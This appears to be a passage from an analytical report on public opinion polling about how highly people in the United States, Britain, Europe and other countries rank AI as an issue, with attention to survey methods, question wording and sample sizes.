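One set of American polls does show AI rising as an issue. The polls come from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm run by the data analyst David Shor. Its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, with surveys up to March 2026, ranks AI 29th out of 39 issues but reports that AI's importance rose more than any other issue's over the previous year.

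Some press coverage made the result sound stronger. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. This comes from the same polling that ranked AI 29th, and those five were among only ten issues ranked below AI. Guns and abortion divide the parties, but few voters treated them as priorities in early 2026. In Echelon's February list, each got 2% even with first and second choices combined.

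The rise deserves some weight because a single pollster compared AI with dozens of other issues. But an issue that starts near 39th has more room to rise than one in third place, which can gain two places at most. Blue Rose does not publish the question behind the ranking, and the rank depends on how finely the firm divides the issues. Blue Rose ranks "gas prices" and "child care" separately among its 39 issues, whereas Echelon would count both under the cost of living.

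The sample size is also uncertain. News reports of the ranking often cite 8,559 people surveyed on 22–25 January 2026, but in the slides that figure appears to belong to the next page, which covers optimism and pessimism about AI. Blue Rose recruits through online panels, usually made up of people who have signed up to take surveys, so its sample is not random, whereas Gallup selects telephone numbers at random.

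Blue Rose Research tests political messages for how much they increase support for Democrats. Its slides summarise experiments on more than a thousand short videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI did better than videos on other topics. One of them promised a guaranteed new job, healthcare and housing to anyone whose job AI eliminates. This is evidence that a message about AI can persuade people, which is possible even when few of them rank AI highly as an issue. The firm also has a professional interest in the finding, which could have influenced what it chose to ask and publish.

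Answers to two of its questions also show that mentioning AI raises worry. In March, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason in that time. The first figure should be smaller, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. People were apparently answering partly about AI and not only about their jobs.

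### The 2026 midterms

In the exit polls of 3 November 2026, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, both nationally and in every closely contested Senate race, opposed having one built in their community.

A post-election poll seems to suggest otherwise. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

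The two results are compatible, because the exit pollsters asked whether data centres were a factor and Cygnal asked what drove the vote. An issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the main reason for it. The gap between AP-NORC's 35% and Gallup's 1% that autumn is similar.

Echelon Insights tested how far opposition to data centres depends on their connection with AI. In February, 46% opposed a data centre planned for their community and 35% supported it. If it would train AI models, 41% said they would be less likely to support it and 18% more likely. For a data centre that would handle online searches and video streaming, the figures were 24% and 25%. So AI adds to the hostility, but much of it exists without AI. Mills reports a similar mixture in Cygnal's focus groups, where people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works and asked why the country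 needed more of them when GPS and Netflix already worked.

Echelon's 46% opposed, Quinnipiac's 72% in late September and the exit polls' large majorities should not be read as a steady rise, because Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center", Echelon's first question left AI out, and exit polls cover only people who voted. Opposition may well have grown during the year, but these figures cannot show by how much.

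CBS News (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democratic candidates, and that this opposition helped the party. It also reports that in Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, opponents of local construction voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate seat.

The evidence that opposition to data centres affected votes is weaker than it looks. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), 58% of women and 49% of men voted Democratic, or about 54% of all voters. If a large majority of the electorate opposes data centres, most opponents will have voted Democratic simply because most of the electorate did. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. If the issue had decided many votes, some of them should have voted for other candidates. To measure the effect, a pollster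 would have to compare supporters and opponents of data centres with the same party affiliation and past vote.

In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News. That leaves about 3 in 10 for immigration, healthcare, the war, AI and all other issues combined. ABC News gives about 79,500 respondents for its national poll. The two polls may use the same interviews, so they don't count as independent confirmation of each other.

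Local ballots let voters act on the issue more directly. Mills counts 41 local contests on data centres on 3 November, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that covered data centres and other developments. These contests took place only where someone had put the question on the ballot, so they are weak evidence of how the rest of the country ranks the issue. They do show that opponents of data centres can win nearly every local vote even when the issue ranks at the bottom of a national list.

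Although AI ranked low as an issue, polls found support for government action on the industry. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 8 in 10 adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

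### Age, party and education

Most polls include too few people who call AI the top issue to describe them as a group. In July, an asterisk in Gallup's table meant about five people at most, too few to break down by age and education. Pew had about 35, and 2% of a sample the size of Echelon's would be 20. AP-NORC puts its margin of error at 6.0 points for Democrats, 6.2 for Republicans and 9.1 for independents, so even a gap between the parties of 5% to 10% on an issue could be due to chance.

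Answers that enough respondents give can be broken down by group. In Gallup's July poll, 24% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats named immigration. The government or poor leadership was named by 34% of people aged 55 and over and 19% of those under 35, and by 35% of college graduates and 18% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

Only a survey as large as the election polls could do the same for AI. If 1% of ABC News' 79,541 respondents had named AI as their top issue, that would be about 800 people, including about 90 under 30. The pollsters asked some questions of only half the respondents, which would halve those numbers but still leave enough people to compare the parties. An exit poll also covers only voters, not the whole population. Only 11% of these voters were under 30, while 35% were 65 or over.

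How people feel about AI is easier to break down, because everybody answers. Blue Rose Research asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI:

| Group | Optimistic (%) | Pessimistic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 44 | 41 |
| Men | 48 | 39 |
| Women | 40 | 43 |
| Aged 18–34 | 47 | 36 |
| Aged 35–49 | 46 | 40 |
| Aged 50–64 | 43 | 42 |
| Aged 65 and over | 41 | 44 |
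| White, college degree | 46 | 44 |
| White, no college degree | 41 | 43 |
| Black | 47 | 33 |
| Hispanic | 46 | 36 |
| Asian | 48 | 36 |

The differences between groups are modest. Sex and age matter more than education, and Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents are more hopeful than white ones. Question wording matters more than any of these. When the same firm asked about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole and displayed "not sure" as an answer, only 18% were optimistic, while 39% were pessimistic. These results don't show which group ranks AI highest as an issue, since a pessimist may have more urgent worries and an optimist may work in the industry and think about it often.

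The data-centre results are the closest thing to a breakdown of AI's salience by party. The exit polls found that majorities of Republicans and of voters overall opposed local construction. Mills reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said the places that voted for restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is consistent with a July Pew Research Center survey in which 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI. Voters of one party name immigration as an issue far more often than voters of the other, but there is no sign yet of a similar gap on AI.

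Younger people may have a different reason to care about AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the same *Newsweek* event that young union members in Michigan were afraid of what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, and Persily described similar fears among Stanford students. These are impressions from conversations, and if Gallup had asked Mamo's young workers to name the most important problem, they might well have said jobs rather than AI.

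### The American series in one table

The percentages below answer different questions, so they can be compared over time within a row but not between rows.

| Series | What people did | Dates | AI's share or rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Rated the importance of managing thirteen AI problems | June 2018 | Every problem between "somewhat" and "very" important; no rank |
| Gallup | Named the country's most important problem in their own words | Monthly, January–September 2026 | 1% in April, August and September, under 0.5% in the other months (computers and technology) |
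| AP-NORC | Named up to five problems for the government to work on | December 2025 | Outside the top ten, where tenth place had 13% |
| Pew Research Center | Named the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | July 2026 | 2%, ninth at best |
| Echelon Insights | Picked the biggest and second-biggest issue from a list of 15 | February 2026 | Not on the list; "something else" had 3% of first choices |
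| Puck | Picked the biggest and second-biggest issue from a list of 16 | June and July 2026 | 1%, then 2% of first choices; 4% combined in both months |
| Blue Rose Research | Firm's ranking of 39 issues, from online panels | Early 2026 | 29th, with the largest rise in a year |
| Exit polls, in CBS News | Said whether AI data centres were a factor in their vote | 3 November 2026 | A major factor for over half |
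| Cygnal, in Mills | Said what drove their vote | November 2026, after the election | 1%, the lowest of the options |

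## The record for Britain and continental Europe

The Ipsos Issues Index is an open-ended poll in Britain with figures going back to 1974. Each month Ipsos telephones about 1,000 adults in England, Scotland and Wales, asks for the most important issue and then for any others, and sorts the replies under 42 headings. The share of adults whose replies fell under "AI / Technology" rose from 1% in November 2025 to 3% in August 2026.

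### AI in the Issues Index

Ipsos had a heading for AI or technology by September 2025, and possibly earlier. In its *Issues Index September 2025* (2025), one person out of 1,000, a man aged 55 to 64 living in Wales, named AI or technology as the most important issue. Before Ipsos created the heading, answers about AI would have gone under "Other" or a neighbouring heading, so an earlier table without an AI row does not mean that nobody mentioned AI.

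Ipsos (2025) interviewed 1,008 adults in November 2025. Twelve mentioned AI or technology as an important issue, and nobody ranked it first. Ipsos' *Issues Index December 2025* (2025) reports almost the same result. The share of adults mentioning it was 2% in Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026) and 3% in August.

| Interviews | Adults | Mentioned AI / Technology | Named it most important | Place among 42 headings | Mentioned immigration |
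| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–12 November 2025 | 1,008 | 1% | Nobody | 29th–31st | 50% |
| 3–10 December 2025 | 1,017 | 1% | Nobody | 30th–31st | 46% |
| 7–13 January 2026 | 1,004 | 2% | Under 0.5% | 23rd–25th | 41% |
| 5–11 August 2026 | 995 | 3% | 1% | 20th | 42% |

The rise is probably real. In November and December together, 22 of 2,025 people mentioned AI, compared with 26 of 995 in August. If opinion had not changed, a gap that large would occur in about one in 600 comparisons of simple random samples. If Ipsos' weighting doubled the variance, as Gallup's roughly does, the chance would be about one in 40.

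AI's 3% comes from a single month and could be a brief spike, perhaps after a few weeks of news. Social media, which has its own heading, was at 3% in November but 1% in both December and August. The four polls don't show when between January and August AI's increase happened.

Ipsos' monthly charts do not show how many people in Britain name AI as an issue. Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) ranks the eleven issues that people mentioned most, the last of which had 11%, and adds trend charts for five others, among them taxation, Brexit and coronavirus. The figures for AI appear only in the full results, which Ipsos publishes separately, so its absence from the charts does not mean that no one mentioned it.

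The figure for the most important issue is much less reliable than the figure for all mentions. In August, Ipsos reported 1% for AI based on five people. Eight people named "Public services in general", which Ipsos reported as under 0.5%. After weighting, each group counted as about five people, but AI fell just above the 0.5% threshold for rounding up to 1% and public services fell just below it.

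Few of those who mention AI put it first. In August five of the 26 did, compared with more than half of those who mentioned immigration and more than half of those who mentioned the economy. The share for AI was close to the shares for crime (21 of 113) and the health service (50 of 213), which many people add after giving their main answer. Although people gave 2.8 answers on average that month, 97% did not mention AI.

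### The telephone and the headings

Until early 2020 Ipsos interviewed people face to face in their homes. It switched to the telephone in April 2020 and warns users to keep the change in mind when comparing newer results with older ones. People may give shorter or more guarded answers by phone than in person. The share naming Covid as an issue reached 85% in the same month as the switch, so nobody can separate the switch's effect on other issues from the pandemic's.

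The change does not affect the AI figures in the table, which all come from telephone interviews. It matters for comparisons between AI's 3% and the past peaks of other issues. The 3% can fairly be compared with the 40% that climate and the environment reached in November 2021, but the 72% for Europe and Brexit in April 2019 came from the earlier method.

Ipsos also changes its headings. It counted race relations and immigration together until September 2014 and separately after that. Its "AI / Technology" heading is broad, counting a complaint about a broken government website together with fear of losing control of intelligent machines. The published tables do not show how many of August's 26 people were talking about AI.

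Some people with AI in mind may have been counted in a different category. In August, 125 people mentioned unemployment, factory closures or a lack of industry. If one in ten of them was thinking of jobs lost to AI, counting them under AI would add twelve or thirteen people and bring it to just under 4%. AI would need a much larger share of them to reach the top ten, where the tenth issue had 10%.

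### Who mentions AI

Ipsos splits each result by sex, age, income, region and social grade, a British classification based on the occupation of the household's main earner. In August, 5% of people in grades A and B (managers and professionals) mentioned AI or technology, which Ipsos marks as significantly higher than the figure for the whole sample. Nobody in grade C2 (skilled manual workers) mentioned it.

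That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Ipsos tests each of the 42 issues across dozens of groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Some of the differences it marks as significant will therefore be due to chance. The C2 group had only 117 people. If they were like everyone else, about three would have mentioned AI, and a sample that small could easily include none.

The age pattern changed between polls. In November nobody under 35 mentioned AI, and most of those who did were 55 or over. By August about half of those who mentioned it were aged 35 to 54. Women and men were about equally likely to mention it. Ipsos publishes monthly counts for each group, so a year of polls could be combined, which would give a couple of hundred mentions and a more reliable profile.

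### A list that includes AI

In the same month as the January Issues Index, YouGov polled 2,121 British adults for a client, iNHouse, and asked them to choose up to three important issues from a list. "Technology and AI" ranked 13th of 16, with 5% choosing it (YouGov, 2026).

The two polls make a good test of what a list does, because they took place within two weeks of each other and people gave nearly three answers on average in both. The shares are in per cent:

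| Issue | Ipsos, own words, 7–13 January | YouGov, up to three from a list, 18–19 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 41 | 47 |
| Economy | 34 | 36 |
| Health | 24 | 26 |
| Defence | 24 | 24 |
| Cost of living (Ipsos: inflation and prices) | 23 | 54 |
| Housing | 14 | 14 |
| Tax | 11 | 11 |
| Crime | 8 | 12 |
| Environment and climate change | 7 | 16 |
| Brexit (Ipsos: also Europe generally) | 4 | 11 |
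| Technology and AI | 2 | 5 |

Most issues scored about the same either way, but the cost of living, the environment, Brexit and AI all scored at least twice as high when people saw them on a list. The label probably explains much of the gap for the cost of living, because Ipsos records complaints about rent or low wages under other headings. The other three seem to be issues that people care about but do not think of in the first few seconds of a telephone call.

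Including AI on the list raised its share by three points, but it still ranked behind education, welfare benefits and tax. If YouGov's online panel resembles the country, the sample is large enough for the 5% figure to be accurate to within about one percentage point.

The 5% does not belong in YouGov's own regular tracker of the issues facing Britain, because a client's poll can use a different list of issues. When people can choose only three, adding or removing a popular option such as the cost of living changes the scores of all the others. Reading a trend from the tracker also requires checking when AI was added to the list, as with YouGov's American tracker.

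### The official survey

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the government's statistics agency, has asked people about important issues since October 2022, letting them choose as many as they like from a list. Between 7 October and 1 November 2026, 3,520 people aged 16 and over responded (ONS, 2026). The cost of living was chosen by 90%, the National Health Service (NHS) by 79%, the economy by 71%, immigration by 59% and crime by 56%. Employment was chosen by 51%, up from 31% when the series began.

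The ONS bulletin does not report a figure for AI. It covers only some of the answer options and refers readers to a separate dataset for the rest, so the omission is not evidence that few or no people chose AI. Only the full list of options would show whether people could choose it.

The ONS added industrial action to its list of options in December 2022, during a wave of strikes, and 44% chose it straight away. By October 2026 the figure had fallen to 10%, still far above the share of people who raise the issue unprompted. In Ipsos' August poll, three out of 995 people mentioned trade unions or strikes.

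If the ONS does offer AI, or adds it later, the result will almost certainly look very high beside 3%. There is no reliable way to convert one figure into the other. In June 2026, 61% of people chose crime from the ONS list, but in early July only 11% mentioned it to Ipsos. For immigration, the figures were 59% and 43%. A list raises the figure much more for issues that people agree are important but would not name themselves than for issues already on their minds. AI is probably like crime in this respect, but that is a guess based on the January polls.

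In the June survey, ONS (2026) also found that 38% of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the reverse and 43% saw them as equal. The share who saw more risks had been 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024. Over the whole period, "don't know" answers fell from 12% to 5%, so some of the increase may come from people who had no view before.

The ONS reads people a definition of AI before these questions and has revised it several times. Between August 2024 and June 2026 it added self-driving vehicles to the examples, which might have made AI sound more dangerous. On a different question, the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in June 2026. A change of definition is unlikely to be the cause of that rise, because the current definition dates from August 2025.

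Worry about AI grew in Britain over roughly the same period in which more people began to mention it to Ipsos. More than a third of adults see mainly risks, while about one in forty names AI when asked what matters to the country, a gap as large as in the American polls. People were most likely to say that AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake (81%) or use their personal data without consent (77%). Nearly half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk.

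### Germany before ChatGPT

*Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) reports on 15 German surveys conducted between May 2020 and April 2021, with about 1,000 respondents each and 14,988 in total. In an open question, the researchers asked people to name the most important issues related to AI. A majority named none because they had not concerned themselves with AI at all.

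"Concerned" there means that people had given the subject some thought, not that they were worried about it. The finding is about attention, which people must give AI before they can worry about it or rank it as an issue.

Most of those who had thought about it named a particular application, often self-driving cars. Few mentioned an ethical problem. Fairness, accountability and transparency, the principles that official guidelines on AI stress most, were the least common answers. People with more education or more interest in AI were more likely to give an answer.

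Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe two years earlier were given thirteen possible AI problems and rated all of them as important, whereas most Germans who were asked to name problems themselves could not. The countries differ, but the result is consistent with the effect of list questions elsewhere.

Kieslich and colleagues studied whether citizens would press companies and governments to build AI ethically, and found some encouraging evidence in the small group who raised ethical issues. Members of this group tended to avoid AI technology and were more inclined to join public discussions about it. These were intentions reported in a survey, so they may overstate what people did, but the group still resembles a small issue public.

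The study also describes protests that made AI a public matter without requiring people to be interested in the technology. British students protested against a system that had graded their exams automatically, and the authorities withdrew it. If Ipsos had asked these students about the country's problems, they would most likely have said "education". Such answers make it hard to trace AI's early history in polls of this kind, even where the full tables survive.

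The German figures are now useful mainly as a baseline, because the surveys ended more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, during a pandemic that gave people other concerns. In the British survey of June 2026, only a third of adults said they had not knowingly used AI in the past year. Repeating the German question would almost certainly find fewer people with nothing to say, but it would still not show how AI ranks against pensions or migration.

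### Eurobarometer and the national trackers

The main source on issue salience across the European Union is the Standard Eurobarometer, which the European Commission normally runs twice a year in every member state. Respondents choose up to two issues from a list, once for their own country and once for the EU. A wave therefore shows how AI ranks only if the Commission included it in the list. A low score for a related option, such as education or unemployment, does not indicate AI's rank.

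The limit of two answers would also reduce mentions of AI where the list includes it. In Ipsos' August poll, 21 of the 26 people who mentioned AI had named something else first, and some of them would have used both answers before reaching AI. The Commission's separate surveys about AI do not show how it ranks against other issues, because they measure concern or support.

Germany's Politbarometer, a regular poll by the research group Forschungsgruppe Wahlen for the broadcaster ZDF, asks people to name, in their own words, the country's most important problem and then another one, so they can mention AI without being prompted. The headline results, like Ipsos' ranking, feature the leading problems, so AI's absence from them shows only that it is not one of those.

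Respondents to the French survey *Fractures françaises*, which Ipsos conducts for the newspaper *Le Monde* and other partners, choose their main concerns from a list. As with Eurobarometer, it is necessary to check whether the list included AI.

Spain has the closest equivalent to the Issues Index. In its regular barometer, the Centro de Investigaciones Sociológicas, a state research institute, asks people to name, in their own words, up to three problems facing the country. Its published table includes very small categories, so it is the best place on the Continent to look for a figure comparable with Ipsos' 3%. If the table has no row for AI, some Spaniards may still have mentioned it, depending on the size of "other answers".

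## Comparing many countries

In August 2026, 1% of Americans named technology in Gallup's poll and 3% of people in Britain named it in Ipsos's. This threefold gap overstates the difference in concern, because Ipsos invites people to add further issues and recorded an average of 2.8 per person that month, while Gallup records about 1.3. Technology made up roughly 0.8% of all answers in the American poll and 1.1% in the British one, a difference smaller than the rounding in Gallup's table.

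A fair comparison needs one survey that asks the same question, in the same year, by the same method, and allows the same number of answers in every country. Gallup and Ipsos each run a survey of national problems in dozens of countries that comes close, but neither has an answer category for AI. The British research firm Public First asked about AI alongside other concerns in 15 countries, and its figure is far higher than those from open-ended polls.

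### Ranks, percentages and methods

The same percentage can correspond to different ranks in different countries, so comparisons need both figures. Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026) reports a monthly online survey of 30 countries in which people choose their three main worries from a list. In June, 38% of Americans chose corruption, which ranked second behind inflation, while 38% of people in the Netherlands chose immigration control, which ranked first.

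Ranks depend on how finely the pollster divides the issues. Ipsos lists "climate change" and "threats against the environment" separately, and in May they scored 12% and 7%. If no one had chosen both, a combined heading would have scored 19% and ranked seventh, while climate change alone ranked eleventh.

Survey method affects results even within one firm. In June, 34% of British adults in Ipsos' online survey put immigration control among their three worries. In early July, 43% mentioned immigration in its telephone survey, which didn't give them a list. The online survey excludes people over 74 and allows only three choices, and either difference could lower its figure.

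Online samples also represent some countries better than others. In 14 of the 30 countries, including Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa, respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and Ipsos advises readers to treat them as the more "connected" part of it. They may also have heard more about AI than other people in their countries. Comparing India with Japan therefore partly means comparing Indian city-dwellers with the whole Japanese public.

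### Gallup's survey of 107 countries

In 2025 Gallup added a version of its American question to its World Poll, asking, "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" (Gallup, *The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). Between March and October, interviewers asked at least about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries and territories, by telephone or face to face, and people answered in their own words.

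Gallup grouped most of the answers into 12 broad categories. The figures below are medians, so half of the countries had a higher share and half had a lower one.

| Answer category | Median share across 107 countries (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | 23 |
| Work and employment | 10 |
| Politics and government | 8 |
| Safety and security | 7 |
| Food and shelter | 3 |
| Social issues | 3 |
| Environment and climate change | 3 |
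| Health | 3 |
| Education | 2 |
| Immigration | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 1 |
| Media | Under 1 |

None of the 12 categories covers AI or technology, so the published results don't show how many people named them. An answer that AI was destroying jobs was probably counted under work, but most other answers about AI would have fallen outside the categories. In the United States and Canada, a median of 16% named a problem outside them. AI probably makes up at most a small part of that 16%, because technology never exceeded 1% in Gallup's monthly American poll in the first nine months of 2026.

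The share of people who could have named AI is smaller in other high-income countries. Across high-income countries, a median of 65% named one of five leading themes and 28% named one of the seven smaller categories, which leaves about 7% for all other answers, including AI, "none" and "don't know". This is only a rough ceiling on AI's share because medians do not add up exactly.

An issue with a low median across countries can still matter a great deal in one of them. Immigration has a median of 1%, but 21% of people in the United Kingdom named it. Politics has a median of 8%, but 50% of people in Taiwan named it. Even if the median for AI were under 1%, people in a few countries could be much more concerned about it.

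If Gallup did publish an AI figure for each country, readers would have to be careful with the ranking. Even if exactly 1% of people in all 107 countries would name AI, and Gallup interviewed 1,000 in each, chance alone would produce about 18 or 19 mentions in the top country and about 3 in the bottom one, with an average of 10. The top country would appear to be about six times as concerned about AI as the bottom one.

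### Whether *What Worries the World* includes AI

By May 2026, Ipsos had not added AI to the list of topics in its monthly survey of worries, which had run for more than ten years. That month's list had 18 topics, from inflation at 32% and crime and violence at 31% down to access to credit at 2% and Covid-19 at 1%, and none of them mentioned AI or technology. The June report shows only the top five worries, so it is unclear whether Ipsos has added AI since.

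The 18 scores add up to 292%, out of a possible 300% if everyone made three choices, so people used nearly all their choices on the listed topics. The remaining 8 points can't be used to estimate support for AI as an issue, because people seldom look for an option that isn't on the list.

Ireland shows that a survey with a fixed list of answers can miss a major concern. In Gallup's open-ended survey, 49% of people there named affording food or shelter as the country's biggest problem, the highest share anywhere, during a housing crisis. Ipsos's list has no housing option. Its leading Irish worry was healthcare in May 2026, at 41%, and immigration control in June, at 39%. The two surveys took place about a year apart, but a reader who saw only the Ipsos ranking would not learn that people in Ireland were worried about housing. The same could happen with AI on a smaller scale.

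Covid-19 is still on the list of topics even though almost nobody chooses it any more. Pollsters keep old options so that trends stay comparable, and adding AI would disturb the trends of the other topics.

### Public First's poll in fifteen countries

In June 2026, GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported on a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI came ahead of immigration and migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The countries were Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam.

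The result is about the same as AP-NORC's 35% for the American midterms and more than ten times the share in any open-ended poll. The question covered the next five years, let people choose AI as one of several concerns and apparently listed the options. Each of these tends to raise the share for an issue like AI.

The number of concerns each person can choose may matter most. If everyone picks *k* concerns from a list of *m*, the average option scores *k/m*. A score of "just over a third" would therefore be ordinary if people made five choices from a list of fifteen, where the average is 33%, but remarkable if they made three choices from a list of twenty, where the average is 15%. GZERO Media does not give the question's wording, the list, or the number of choices, so AI's place above immigration is more informative than the percentage, although immigration is the leading worry in some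 of these countries and hardly a concern in others.

Earlier questions in the interview may also have prompted people to think about AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that the poll asked which country leads in AI and whose AI models people trust.

Asking about the future can raise AI's rank among specialists too. The insurer AXA, with Ipsos, surveys experts and the public about future risks. Climate change was the top risk for both groups in the 2025 edition (Ipsos, 2025), but AI overtook it among the experts in 2026 (Ipsos, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, 2026). Experts on risk are not typical voters, and a list of risks leaves out concerns such as grocery prices.

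### Which countries worry most about AI

Far more international data exists on how concerned people are about AI than on how highly they rank it as an issue. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries the question about AI in daily life that it asks Americans every year. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Roughly half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Older people, women and those with less education or less internet use were particularly likely to be mainly concerned.

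Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. According to a Russian news summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%), while more people were excited than concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

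Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a survey of 37 countries that found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This may not contradict Pew's headline finding, which was pessimism about jobs and inequality, because a person can like using a chatbot while expecting it to put people out of work. Pew's middle option also includes many people with mixed feelings, 42% in the median country in 2025, and a question about positive and negative feelings may classify them differently.

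The two surveys agree on which countries are more pessimistic about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

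Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately in its yearly AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. On average, 50% said that products and services using AI made them nervous and 51% said they made them excited, so some people must have said both. In Britain, 62% said nervous and 29% said excited. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the anxious English-speaking countries. The set of countries surveyed has changed since 2022, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out, so a rise in average nervousness could come from adding nervous countries.

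National averages can hide how much people within a country disagree. In 2024 the International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes that run the same questions in many countries, asked about specific uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about six in ten adults across 29 countries worried that AI would take over many jobs. The paper attributes only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to differences between countries, and the rest to differences among people in the same country.

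Even a 5 to 7% share of the variance can mean large differences between countries. If the jobs question were yes or no and 60% said yes, the total variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Six per cent of that is 0.0144, and its square root is 0.12, so countries would typically sit about 12 points above or below the average. That is enough for a news story about national character, even though people within each country differ far more.

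The ranking of countries also depends on the use of AI in question. Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than people in other countries with driverless cars and with robots performing surgery. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars, but were close to the average on surgery. Concern about all three was highest in the Philippines.

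In 2020, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Respondents widely expected AI to have a large effect on society. The researchers sorted feelings about AI into four themes: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. The mix differed by country, so national differences in feeling existed before ChatGPT. Like Zhang and Dafoe's American study, the survey was entirely about AI, so it does not show how AI ranked among other issues.

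### National polls outside Europe and the United States

In some countries, long-running national polls could show AI's rank without an international survey. In Canada, Nanos Research asks people to name their top national concern, unprompted, and publishes a four-week rolling average. Canada is a good place to look because half of its adults are more concerned than excited about AI. AI competes there with inflation, which 52% of Canadians chose in Ipsos' international survey in May 2026, and unemployment, which 29% chose, up 8 points in a month.

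Ipsos also runs an Issues Monitor in Australia, in which people choose issues from a list. Australians are among the most worried people in Pew's surveys, but most of the national evidence on AI is about concern rather than how people rank it against other issues. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), from the pro-regulation Safe AI Campaign, reports that 46% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and almost two-thirds thought it was moving too fast. Its summary says that "most" Australians see more risk than benefit, although 46% is less than half.

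In its survey on daily life, Japan's Cabinet Office asks which policy areas the government should work on and lets people choose many from a list. A score for AI there would look high for the same reasons as one from Britain's ONS. For South Korea, the closest evidence is concern about unemployment, which was the leading worry in Ipsos' May survey at 44%. South Koreans are also among the most likely people in the world to expect AI to destroy jobs. But the share choosing unemployment was one percentage point lower than a year earlier, so fear of AI does not seem to be raising it much.

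In India, the research programme Lokniti asks voters after national elections which issue mattered most to them. The question is open-ended, but it is asked too rarely to track a fast-changing subject. Latinobarómetro in Latin America and Afrobarometer in Africa ask people to name their country's most important problems in their own words, and Afrobarometer accepts up to three answers from each person. These surveys are the best places to look for a figure comparable with the British one.

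Other problems draw more concern in those regions. In Ipsos' May survey, 64% of South Africans chose unemployment, and 57% of Mexicans and 48% of Brazilians chose crime. In Gallup's survey, 81% of people in low-income countries named one of the five leading themes, compared with 65% in high-income ones.

Anyone searching for older questions can start with Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a public database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries. It sorts similar questions into 37 groups so that users can track them over time. The groups are often small. The one on concern about AI displacing jobs has three questions from two countries, which shows how rarely pollsters in different places have asked the same thing. Because the database collects questions about AI, polls that listed AI as one answer among forty are easy to miss.

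### Do worried countries rank AI higher?

The Gallup and Ipsos surveys cannot show whether countries' views of AI's effect on society are related to how highly they rank AI as an issue, because neither has a figure for AI in any of the countries it compares. Public First's data could, because the same people in 15 countries judged AI's effect and said what concerned them most. But GZERO Media gives people's top concerns only for all the countries combined.

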